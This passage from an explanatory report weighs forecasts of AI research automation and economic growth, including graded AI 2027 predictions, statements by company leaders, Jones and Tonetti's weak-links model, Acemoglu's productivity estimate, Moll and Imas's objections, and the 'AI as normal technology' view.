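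All these dates are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development. The group made this condition explicit in August, having left it unclear before. If the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 were 60% on that condition, and the chance of a slowdown long enough to delay it beyond 2027 were 25%, the overall chance would be 45%. The condition matters more because the forecasters want such a slowdown. They think companies are not on track to make a Superhuman AI Researcher safe, and they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

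### *AI 2027* compared with events

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded numerical predictions they had helped make in *AI 2027*. They estimated in February that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. They raised this to about 75% as more data came in, and in August the group behind *AI 2027* gave a range of 70% to 90%.

The average combines very different results. The scenario predicted that AI's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, so the gain was about a fifth of what was predicted. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons were on schedule compared with a typical run of the group's model at the scenario's speed, but progressed at 66% of the pace of the curve in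 the original graph, which contained an error.

The written story has also been only partly accurate. It correctly described coding agents that work more like employees than tools, and it predicted coding automation in early 2026. It also predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects into one effort in mid-2026, but the forecasters had seen no sign of this by August.

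Adjusting the scenario's timetable for the actual pace of progress gives another forecast. The scenario set full coding automation for the start of 2027, 1.75 years after publication. At 75% of the scenario's pace, it would take 2.3 years and arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028. This assumes that a steady lag in revenue, benchmarks and data centres means an equal lag in automating research.

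The newsletter Second Thoughts challenged that assumption, pointing out that uplift was only 17% of what the forecasters had predicted for that point, by their own estimate. The overall 65% mainly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which are less closely tied to what AI can do in practice. One of the forecasters replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Part of the shortfall in uplift arose because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

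By November, the estimated speed-up from AI was 1.7, about five months ahead of the scenario. Uplift, the measure most relevant to automated research, had gone from furthest behind schedule to ahead of it within a year. Either AI's contribution rose very quickly in 2026 or at least one of the estimates was badly wrong. The grades do not yet cover the scenario's boldest predictions, which are that AI will take over research and quickly become superintelligent in 2027.

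### What company leaders expect

Leaders of AI companies give similar dates. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) said that the company had met the first goal and was making strong progress towards the second.

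OpenAI uses "intern" to mean a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. The intern is also unreliable. Udinmwen (2026) reported in November, in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, that OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They failed at 75% of complex coding tasks that involved running models efficiently. An agent that sometimes finishes several days' work can still fail at many half-day tasks, so a company could not yet leave it in charge of a project.

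Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects AI to become better than people at almost everything. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that this could not be more than a few years away if exponential progress continued, which he considered likely but not certain. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made that prediction testable and judged it unlikely to come true.

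Moll and Imas (2026) report in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that Amodei has said AI could raise economic growth to about 10% to 15% a year. That is several times faster than any rich economy grows today, but a third to a half of the 30% usually considered explosive growth. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner has written that growth could reach 30% a year or more within a decade, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to expect the economy to double repeatedly in the 2030s.

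In October 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank that one of the company's internal models had American output reaching $44 trillion by 2030 under certain conditions, compared with a little over $30 trillion now. Clark himself said this sounded extreme, according to the Chinese news service 财联社 (2026) in *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控*. Such an increase over four years implies growth of 9% or 10% a year, or less in real terms if the dollar figure includes inflation. Moll and Imas note that in Anthropic's published economic model, growth reaches double digits only in the scenario labelled "extreme".

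These leaders have a commercial interest in such predictions. When Clark spoke, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its expected value had reportedly just fallen from about $2 trillion to around $1.5 trillion. Investors will pay more for a company if they believe its product will soon do most research. Targets such as OpenAI's also help to attract staff, and they reflect a company's aims as much as its expectations.

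The predictions still have some value despite this interest, because company researchers can use unreleased models every day. The AI Futures Project reports that some researchers it respects predict early automation in private as well as in public, which marketing alone would not explain. But it gives these claims little weight, since many other researchers expect later dates.

Amodei seems less certain in his spending decisions than in his predictions about AI's abilities. In February 2026 he said Anthropic was not buying even more computing power because a company that misjudged growth by one year could go bankrupt, as Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*. This caution is consistent with expecting extraordinary AI within a few years, because he may still not know when customers will pay for it.

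### Between automated research and a transformed economy

Even if a Superhuman AI Researcher arrived in 2027, several things would have to happen before output growth changed much. The researcher would first have to produce AI that was good at other kinds of work, such as engineering, law and management. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects this step to be quick, but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He also distinguishes the date an ability arrives from the date it affects the physical world.

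AI would then need enough chips to do a large part of the economy's thinking, while AI companies would want the same chips for further research. Employers would have to trust the systems and reorganise work around them. Even Top-Expert-Dominating AI would need robots to do physical work and trials to test new drugs.

The AI Futures Model does not track how AI changes the wider economy or how those changes feed back into AI progress, as METR points out. Lifland adjusts his forecasts by hand for the automation of chip design and production, which he thinks could make a substantial difference within about a year. The adjustment applies to when AI will become superintelligent and does not provide a date for faster growth in output.

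One can therefore accept the early dates for AI and reject the predictions about growth without contradiction, as Moll and Imas roughly do. They believe an explosion in AI's abilities has already begun, but they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and think 4% to 5% more reasonable. If faster growth began in 2030, the economy would double by 2035 at 15% a year, or by about 2046 at 4.5%.

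## The view that the hardest tasks to automate will hold growth back for decades

Very capable AI might still raise growth slowly if production depends on tasks that machines do not yet do. Economists call such tasks weak links, because they limit output however cheap the other tasks become. The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti argue that weak links will spread the effects of AI over decades.

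This view is compatible with very capable AI. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) allows that AI and advanced robots may become able to do every task a person can, and thinks growth could well accelerate as a result. In a talk in May 2026, he said he expected AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. But he expects this to take something like 30 years rather than five, because growth cannot speed up much until machines do the vast majority of weak links.

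### Why unlimited output of some tasks adds so little

The idea draws on the O-ring theory that the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993, partly inspired by the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle exploded after rubber seals called O-rings turned brittle in record cold and leaked, according to the blog Conversable Economist, and better engines or computers would not have saved it.

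Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, express this with a production function in which σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below one. In its simplest form it is

output^((σ − 1)/σ) = task 1^((σ − 1)/σ) + task 2^((σ − 1)/σ) + …

where "task 1" is the amount of the first task that the economy gets done, and so on. If σ is one half, the exponent is −1 and the formula becomes

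1 ÷ output = 1 ÷ task 1 + 1 ÷ task 2 + …

Suppose there are only two tasks, the economy does 10 units of each, and output is 5. If machines raise the first task to 1,000 units, output rises to 9.9. Even if they raise it to infinity, output is only 10, because total output can never exceed the amount of the scarcest task.

The effect of making some tasks free and unlimited depends on *s*, their share of GDP:

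new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Jones's favourite example is software, which makes up about 2% of American GDP. With σ at one half, free and unlimited software would make the country about 2% richer. The gain would come only once, and growth would then return to its previous rate.

| Tasks that become free and unlimited | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
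| Software (2% of GDP) | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive labour (a third of GDP) | 11% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| Half of GDP | 19% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

The second row uses Jones and Tonetti's assumption that half of what workers earn pays for cognitive work. (They give the gain at σ = 0.3 as 18%, but the formula yields 19%.) If σ were one, even free software would make output infinite.

These gains are much smaller than those Erdil and Besiroglu calculated for partial automation, because the formula keeps the amount of every other task fixed. In practice, displaced workers would look for other work. If they were as useful in the remaining tasks as the people and equipment already there, automating all cognitive labour at σ = 0.3 would raise output by 78% instead of 19%.

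The software example also shows only the value of having more of what software does today. AI that drafted contracts or ran a warehouse would take over other tasks, which have their own shares of GDP.

### How easily one task can make up for another

Computing offers some evidence that σ is low. Jones notes that someone with a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but is not 100 million times more productive. The share of income that American businesses pay for computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. If σ is below one, an input's share of income should fall as the input becomes very cheap.

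By contrast, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) report in *Is Software Eating the World?* that the share of income going to software, including software research, has risen sharply in the United States since 2017, mostly within the industries that produce software. Neither trend measures σ directly, because in Jones and Tonetti's own model cheaper machines lower capital's share of income, but giving machines more tasks raises it.

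Jones and Tonetti base their value for σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, on studies of how easily capital replaces labour. They cite a review of many studies that favours 0.3, and two recent papers with estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. They treat these estimates as upper limits on σ, because capital also replaces labour when firms hand whole tasks over to machines, and so they use 0.3.

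Bontadini and colleagues estimate the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.54, using data on nine industries in 12 countries from 1998 to 2019. When they divided capital into three kinds, the elasticities between inputs were all below one, ranging from 0.38 to 0.89. They then simulated a fall of 10% a year in the price of computers, software and communications equipment. Within 30 years, this equipment's share of costs fell to nothing, while the labour share rose.

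However, they caution that such estimates combine two things: how easily machines replace people within a task, and how easily one task makes up for another. Separating them would take data on individual tasks. The estimates also predate the spread of today's AI, which could change how firms combine tasks. Online retailers, for example, skip some of the tasks of running a shop rather than automating them. The evidence that σ is below one is fairly good, but σ's exact value is uncertain, and the table above shows how much that value matters.

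### Weak links in research

Faster research is the natural way around a weak link, but research may have weak links of its own. Benjamin Jones, who wrote the 2019 paper on AI and growth with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones, argues this in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). As Bazzichi and colleagues summarise it, research steps that are hard to improve become bottlenecks and limit how much AI can add to the production of ideas.

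If AI became infinitely good at steps that make up half the cost of research, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between research steps were one half, research effort would permanently double. On the economy-wide estimates, this would eventually make technology only about 26% more advanced.

Charles Jones observes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. AI is similarly weak at choosing research questions, though this may change.

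Physical testing may be an obstacle that is harder to overcome. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, argues that AI can repeat nearly every stage of software research thousands of times on a computer, whereas drugs and chips need physical testing. The need to test chips physically is a problem for Davidson and colleagues' 13% threshold, which depends mostly on chip research and assumes that no task is a bottleneck.

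### What automation has contributed since 1950

American growth has stayed near 2% a year through more than a century of automation. Jones and Tonetti argue that automation has still contributed most of that growth.

In their model, a firm gives a task to a machine once the machine becomes cheaper than a worker. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people:

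productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

The baseline includes people getting better at their tasks and every other source of productivity. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in American private business between 1950 and 2023, the baseline was −0.1% a year, the capital share was 35% and the lead for machines was 3.6 percentage points a year. Together these account for productivity growth of about 1.2% a year.

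To calculate the machines' lead, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how many tasks firms had automated, which no official statistics record. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches sources and writes reports. For each sector, it listed at least 100 essential tasks that people could in principle do and estimated how far firms had automated each one at roughly ten-year intervals. By these estimates, the average automated share in private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

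Jones and Tonetti then found that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but never taken on a new task, at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Machines would have become extremely good at the third of tasks they already did, but those tasks would have become so cheap that further improvement would hardly have mattered. Capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing, compared with an actual 42% in 2023.

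The same exercise gives smaller losses for individual industries, partly because the losses had less time to build up. Freezing automation in 1987 would have removed 57% of productivity growth in car manufacturing, 50% in retail and 20% in computers.

The 87% figure is sensitive to the value of σ. It falls to 57% with σ at 0.1, and with σ at 0.5 the loss exceeds all the growth that took place. The automation rate matters even more. If the true rate were half of what ChatGPT reported, the machines' lead would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the result would almost disappear. In the January 2026 version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key weak link in their findings.

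### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti then used the model to simulate the future. In the simulations, new ideas make machines much better at their tasks and people slightly better, so firms automate more tasks. Output rises, and part of the extra output pays for more research. Automation speeds up both production and the discovery of ideas, as it does in the models that predict explosive growth, but in these simulations σ is 0.3.

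In the first simulation, AI continues the historical pattern of automation in private business. Growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be if growth stayed at 2%. The results for the first 75 years are almost the same whether machines eventually take over every task or people always keep 3% of them.

In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they have improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If some do, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which the model sets at 0.5% a year. Jones and Tonetti suggest that some tasks will need people for at least several decades, such as running a kindergarten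 class or rewiring an old building.

The two simulations differ in how strongly growth feeds further growth. Jones and Tonetti measure this feedback with a number that must exceed one for growth to accelerate without limit. It is 0.95 in the first simulation and 2.06 in the second. Even at 0.95, with the population growing by 1% a year, economic growth would approach 19% a year, though extremely slowly. If σ were somewhat higher, at 0.5, their approximate formula would put the number at about 1.3, but at today's growth rate the explosion would still be more than a century away.

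Both simulations begin in 2020. The second starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the long-run American rate, so its date is best read as meaning that an explosion would come about 40 years after the whole economy began to behave like the computer industry. In the first, some of the acceleration comes from assuming that an unexplained drag of 0.6 points a year on productivity gradually fades.

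The numbers have also changed between versions. Unless otherwise stated, the numbers here are from the version of 29 March 2026. In the first simulation, the extra income in 2060 was 19% in January, 13% in March and 15% in the slides for Jones's May talk. In the second simulation, growth in 2040 is 13% in the slides, up from 9.6%. Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, discusses a later version that uses a σ of 0.2.

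### The race between automation and bottlenecks

Bottlenecks slow growth in these models because machine work loses value as it becomes plentiful. Davidson and colleagues accept this but find that growth can still become explosive if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough.

Jones and Tonetti's equations give an idea of how fast that is. Once machine work is so plentiful that only human tasks limit output,

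growth of output per person ≈ improvement of people + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)

The automation rate is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. When machines take over a task, its workers can move to the remaining tasks, and the economy has one fewer weak link. A 1% fall in the number of human tasks therefore raises output by more than 1%. The table shows the automation rate needed for different growth rates if people improve by 0.5% a year.

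| Growth of output per person | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 3.4% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| 10% a year | 7.0% | 6.1% | 4.4% |
| 30% a year | 19% | 16% | 12% |

If σ is 0.3, explosive growth would require machines to take over about a sixth of the remaining human tasks every year, roughly ten times the rate since 1950. By ChatGPT's estimate, people still did 19% of tasks in 2023. If machines took over a sixth of the remainder each year, people would do about 1% after 15 years.

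The value of σ matters a lot if automation stops partway, as in the software example, but much less if automation continues. Across the range in the table, the rate of automation needed for 30% growth varies by a factor of about one and a half. That rate differs from the historical one by a far larger factor.

Such a pace might not last, because the final tasks may be the slowest to automate. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model machines that learn tasks from data in *Data-Driven Automation*. In cases where the economy eventually automates every task, the share left to people falls ever more slowly. If that share were inversely proportional to time, for example, and one halving took ten years, the next two would take 20 and 40. Growth in their model can still become explosive once capital accumulates, while wages stagnate.

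### Objections to the slow simulation

Dominic Coey argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) that the model contains little that is specific to AI. His criticism, which used the January numbers, includes several proposed changes:

- **Research aimed at bottlenecks.** In the model, each new idea improves machines at every task in the same proportion. In reality, companies would have strong reasons to work on whichever tasks were holding output back.
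- **AI that improves AI.** The model has a single stock of ideas, so it cannot represent a feedback loop within AI research that runs faster than progress elsewhere.
- **Digital workers.** AI could count as a third kind of input, which firms can accumulate like capital but which does the work of people.
- **Better tools for people.** In the model, either a person or a machine does a task. If they worked on it together, better machines would also make people more productive at the bottleneck tasks.

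The first proposal is the most damaging, and Jones's own account supports it. He points out that weak links earn high returns because they are scarce, which is why companies would try to automate them. But companies may still fail to automate some tasks for technical reasons. The third proposal, adding digital workers, changes less than it seems to, because machines in the model can already replace people completely in any task they can do cheaply. Digital workers would speed up growth only if they could do tasks that other machines could not. Coey acknowledges that proposing extensions is much easier than building a model with them.

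He also objects to calibrating the model on the past 40 years or more, because the last three to five years may have brought information that should change the forecast. McCluskey similarly argues that the data Jones and Tonetti use, which end between 2017 and 2023, stop too early to show much effect from AI systems that can learn many kinds of task.

McCluskey expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. He thinks robots will be able to do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and he attributes almost all of his disagreement with Jones to that date. σ would still matter once human labour no longer limited growth, contrary to McCluskey's view, because the same equations apply to any input that remains scarce. He expects energy to be among the limits on growth after 2030, and an energy shortage would limit growth more if σ were low.

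His evidence is also thinner on robots than on cognitive work. He relies partly on METR's time horizons, which come mostly from software tasks, and claims that the trend extends to physical ones. He argues that the remaining problems with robots are mainly ordinary hardware engineering, but these can still take many years to solve. Jones draws a comparison with self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after driverless vehicles completed a desert race run by DARPA, the American defence research agency.

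### How far the disagreement is about economics

Most of the dispute is about the speed of automation. Jones and Tonetti's equations produce either 2.5% growth or a growth explosion, depending mainly on how fast machines improve, and McCluskey thinks the same model would produce his forecast with his assumptions. Neither side expects AI to reach a permanent ceiling, and Jones agrees that growth could eventually explode.

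The slow simulation probably underestimates how quickly cognitive tasks will be automated. Its automation rate is based on the years since 1950, so it doesn't reflect how quickly AI has recently learned to write software, prove theorems and design experiments. There is much less reason to expect physical tasks to be automated faster than in the past.

Suppose AI made all cognitive labour free and unlimited within ten years, while robots did not improve. With σ at 0.3, output would rise by between 19% and 78%, depending on how useful displaced workers were in other jobs. That would add roughly 2 to 6 percentage points to yearly growth for a decade, before counting any faster research or investment. Growth would be well above the 2.5% of the slow simulation, but it would not be explosive or lasting unless robots took over physical work too.

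One important economic disagreement between the camps is whether companies can direct research at the tasks holding growth back. If they can, each task that becomes a bottleneck will attract the money and machine labour needed to automate it, and the historical rate will be a poor guide. If the last tasks are hard because they need physical tests, long experience or a human presence, extra research will speed up automation much less.

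## The view that AI's economic effects will be modest or gradual

Weak links are one of several reasons to expect slow growth. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu doubts that AI will do much of the economy's work cheaply within a decade. Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas expect AI's abilities to improve rapidly but think growth will respond slowly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that institutions will determine the pace of change, however capable the models are. People often conflate these arguments, but evidence against one may barely weaken another. For example, an AI that outperformed every living scientist next year would be strong evidence against Acemoglu's view but much weaker evidence against Moll and Imas's.

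### Acemoglu's estimate of less than 0.1 point a year

In 2024 Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage point a year to total factor productivity growth over the following decade. He relied on a standard result called Hulten's theorem. If a task becomes cheaper, productivity in the whole economy rises by the saving multiplied by the task's share of GDP:

productivity gain = share of GDP from tasks that AI affects × average cost saving

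For example, cutting the cost of work worth 4% of GDP by a quarter raises productivity by 1%. Acemoglu calculated the affected share by multiplying the share of tasks exposed to AI (those it could speed up considerably) by the fraction of those for which using AI is profitable. He calculated the cost saving by multiplying the saving on labour by labour's share of the cost.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used different inputs in the same formula and got about 0.7 points a year. The first three columns of figures below come from MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. The last column shows Acemoglu's ten-year result with only that input changed to Aghion and Bunel's value.

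| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Acemoglu's result with this input changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Fraction for which AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.4% |
| Saving on labour | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.7% |
| **Gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** | **10** | – |

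The exposed share makes the most difference, and part of that difference comes from how exposure is defined. Acemoglu's 20% comes from a study of whether a language model could greatly reduce the time each task takes. Aghion and Bunel's 60% comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require. A job can draw on abilities that AI has and still contain few tasks that AI can take over. The second study also did not measure shares of GDP, so Aghion and Bunel had to assume that the exposed share of GDP would be similar.

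Aghion and Bunel have a better case on the fraction of suitable tasks for which AI is worth using. Their estimate and Acemoglu's both come from research on computer vision, which found that this fraction was 23% at the prices of the time. Acemoglu kept that figure for the whole decade. Aghion and Bunel let computing costs fall by 22% a year, which raises it to about 50% after ten years. If costs halved every year, it would reach about 80%.

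Acemoglu's inputs also describe the AI of 2023. His cost savings come from trials in which an assistant helped people answer customers or write documents faster, whereas AI now does some whole tasks alone at very low cost. But even if AI did his 4.6% of tasks for free, productivity would rise by only 2.5% over the decade. His estimate is badly out of date only if AI can now do a much larger share of the economy's work. That is likely for office work, because agents can work for hours, while the models of 2023 mostly answered one request at a time.

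More recent inputs give a very wide range of estimates. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute, describes three scenarios for 2030. When the MIT Stone Center converted these into productivity growth, AI added 0.12 percentage points a year in the modest scenario, 0.51 in the substantial one and 2.10 in the extreme one. The modest inputs are close to Acemoglu's. In the extreme scenario, AI affects half of all tasks, firms use it for 60% of the work in them, and the cost of that work falls by 55%. The productivity figures are six-year averages, and growth in the extreme scenario accelerates sharply within that period. GDP growth reaches 15% a year by 2030, when AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. An estimate like Acemoglu's therefore remains possible given what is known in 2026, but it is at the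 low end of the range.

Other methods mostly suggest that AI will add about one percentage point to annual productivity growth. Aghion and Bunel, comparing AI with earlier technologies, estimate 1.3 points if it matches electricity in Europe in the 1920s, or 0.8 if it matches computers in the United States around 2000. The economist Jonathan Haskel, in a talk abstract from the research institute MS2Discovery, extrapolates from investment in software and gets up to one point for American labour productivity and 0.3 for Europe. Anthropic used records of what people do with its Claude models to estimate 0.7 to 1.8 points, according to *AI Economics* (2026). This range may be too high, because people bring Claude the tasks it is good at.

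Acemoglu's formula cannot produce explosive growth, whatever the inputs. If AI did every task for free and labour made up 57% of costs, the formula would give a gain of 57% over ten years, or 4.6% a year. The formula rests on Hulten's theorem, which is accurate only for small changes, and it leaves out machines that build machines and machines that find ideas. Aghion and Bunel consider their estimate a lower bound because it excludes AI's effect on research, though they add that weak competition among AI suppliers could reduce the gains.

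Acemoglu has barely changed his view. In June 2026 he still expected AI to raise productivity by about 0.55% over a decade and GDP by 1% to 1.5% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*). He accepts that something close to AGI would bring huge gains but doubts that it is near, partly because he thinks models cannot make non-obvious connections between ideas from different fields. The October proof about the zeta function, which made two existing methods compatible, is hard to reconcile with that claim. His complaint that AI fails where human judgement matters most fits the tests of research taste better. In October posts collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), he granted that current models are impressive but suggested that the labs may be building "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence.

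An effect of 0.07 points a year would be too small to see in national statistics, because productivity growth varies by far more than that from one year to the next. The data can therefore show that Acemoglu's estimate is too low but can hardly confirm it, and so far they do neither. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper based mostly on analysis from June, judge AI's effect on productivity growth small and attribute the recent pickup to older causes. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, writing in November, sees signs of a small gain but calls them debatable. Acemoglu would be clearly wrong if productivity growth rose by half a point for several years, mainly in the industries that use AI most, or if firms found AI profitable for far more than 5% of the economy's tasks.

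### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas doubt that growth will reach double digits in the next 10 to 15 years, and their baseline is 4% to 5%, because of how AI's abilities turn into GDP. They recommend first asking how much richer a country will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate that implies. A doubling already sounds like a great deal but takes only 4.7% a year, and 10% a year would make the economy more than four times as large. If growth stayed at 2% for the first five years, doubling on time would take about 6% a year for the next ten. This method is a good check on careless forecasts, but people formed their sense of a plausible income in an economy growing at 2%, so their surprise at a large number is weak evidence against it.

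Moll and Imas agree that explosive growth is possible in growth theory. They show that a textbook model produces it with innocent-looking numbers once capital can replace labour, but they think this result requires five assumptions to hold at the same time.

Rapid growth would require automation to be fast and to reach the whole economy. In Jones and Tonetti's equations, with σ at 0.3, output per person grows by 10% only if machines take over about 6% of the remaining human tasks each year. That is three to four times the rate since 1950, which looks achievable for office work but much harder for physical work. Automating individual tasks may not be enough either. Imas and co-authors distinguish AI that is competent at individual tasks from AI that can coordinate work within a firm, according to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds*. Until AI can coordinate,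 a million AI workers are worth less than a million new employees, because people have to divide up the work and pass it on.

The best reply is that rapid growth does not require complete automation. In Potlogea and Ho's simulation, growth can pass 20% when AI does 30% of tasks, though the model leaves out robots. Automating 30% of tasks is a weaker assumption than economy-wide automation, but still a demanding one.

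AI's effect on economic growth depends partly on how much people spend on what machines produce, because GDP growth is roughly the average growth of the economy's parts, weighted by spending. Suppose automated goods and services grow by 30% a year and everything else by 2%. Total growth is 10% if the automated part receives 29% of spending, but only 5% if falling prices reduce its share to 11%. Moll and Imas think spending would shift to scarce physical inputs, services that people want from other people, and "messy jobs". *The task is not the job* makes the case for messy jobs, arguing that a job need not disappear even if AI can do most of its tasks.

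This is probably their strongest point, because the prices of automated goods would fall fastest if automation succeeded. But new firms could design their work without the messy jobs that established firms depend on, and machines might make new products that attract spending. GDP may also measure such products poorly. Trammell notes that GDP is a good measure of prosperity under stylised conditions, where everyone has the same tastes and spends the same share of income on each good however rich they are. People could therefore become much better off while measured growth stayed at 5%.

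**Weak demand could limit growth from AI, because firms invest to produce what they can sell.** If income moves from workers, who spend most of it, to owners who already have all they want, firms may cut production. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, from Imas's newsletter, describes this case and another in which automation reduces saving and the capital stock shrinks. Output falls only under extreme conditions, but a milder shortage of demand could still slow growth. But owners also add to demand when they build data centres and robots, and governments can tax and redistribute income. At present, AI is adding to demand. Using the Federal Reserve's economic model, Furman estimates that data-centre construction has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, and by 0.6% together with the rise in share prices, in an economy already at full employment. He sees a risk that the boom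 might reverse.

**AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy much value.** Such incidents would have to be enormous to slow growth much on their own. Cutting growth from 15% to 10% in one year would take losses of about 5% of the previous year's output, or roughly $1.5 trillion in the United States. After a single disaster, growth would also be faster the following year as firms recovered. Attacks could do more damage to growth indirectly, by making companies and regulators reluctant to give AI control of important systems.

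**Automated research makes technology improve explosively.** This would help, but double-digit growth does not strictly require it, because machines that build machines could be enough. Without cheap, capable robots, however, most of the growth would have to come from faster technological progress. The effects of automated research would differ widely between fields. EconoTimes reports scenarios in which AI takes over the nonphysical work of research, and scientific output doubles in some fields but rises 15-fold in computer science and statistics. Output would be expected to double in a field where half the work is physical and gets no faster. Davidson and colleagues again reply that automating new tasks quickly enough can overcome such bottlenecks.

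Multiplying the probabilities of the five assumptions makes double-digit growth look less likely than it is. If each had a 70% chance of holding and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be 17%. But AI that could automate research would also speed up automation elsewhere, so the assumptions aren't independent, and at least one isn't strictly necessary.

Moll and Imas have a stronger case on timing, because robots, power stations and factories take years to build even when demand for them is high. Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, bottlenecks and the pace of automation, and concluded that none decisively rules it out. But they were estimating the odds of explosive growth this century, whereas Moll and Imas write about the next 10 to 15 years, so both pairs could be right.

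A year of growth above 10% in a large, rich economy before about 2040 would refute the forecast, unless the economy was just recovering from a recession. Moll has bet against an even larger jump, and *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) accounts for recoveries by measuring growth from the previous peak. An earlier sign that the forecast might be wrong would be if automated goods kept a large share of spending while their prices collapsed.

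### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, class AI with electricity and the internet as a normal technology, so they are not predicting a small effect. They oppose the view of AI as something like a separate species, autonomous and potentially superintelligent. Their thesis is a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, which is the part relevant to growth, and advice on how to treat AI.

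This view rests on the difference between inventing a method and putting it to use. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divides the process into four stages: invention, innovation, early adoption and adaptation. Language models are an invention, and a code editor built on a language model is an innovation. In early adoption, individuals use the editor to make simple apps. In adaptation, people and organisations change how they do things in response to the technology. Each stage moves at its own pace, and tests of models measure only invention.

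The electrification of factories shows why adaptation can take so long. Aghion and Bunel describe how early electric factories kept the layout of water mills, in which one central shaft drove every machine. Large productivity gains began in the 1910s, when small motors let each machine run independently and owners rearrange the floor around the work. This was about thirty years after the technology became available.

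Safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI use to lag decades behind what the technology can do where mistakes are dangerous, because institutions, organisations and regulators limit how quickly it can spread. Developers also discover many failures only when a system is in real use, so they have to expand its use in small steps where a failure could kill someone.

The two returned to the problem of mistakes in a February 2026 paper with several co-authors, which proposes measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, as the Berkman Klein Center (2026) reported. Two agents can both be 90% accurate but differ in reliability. If one always succeeds at nine kinds of task and always fails at a tenth, an employer can learn which work to give it. If the other fails at random one time in ten, someone has to check everything it does. Only the first would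 save much labour where errors are costly.

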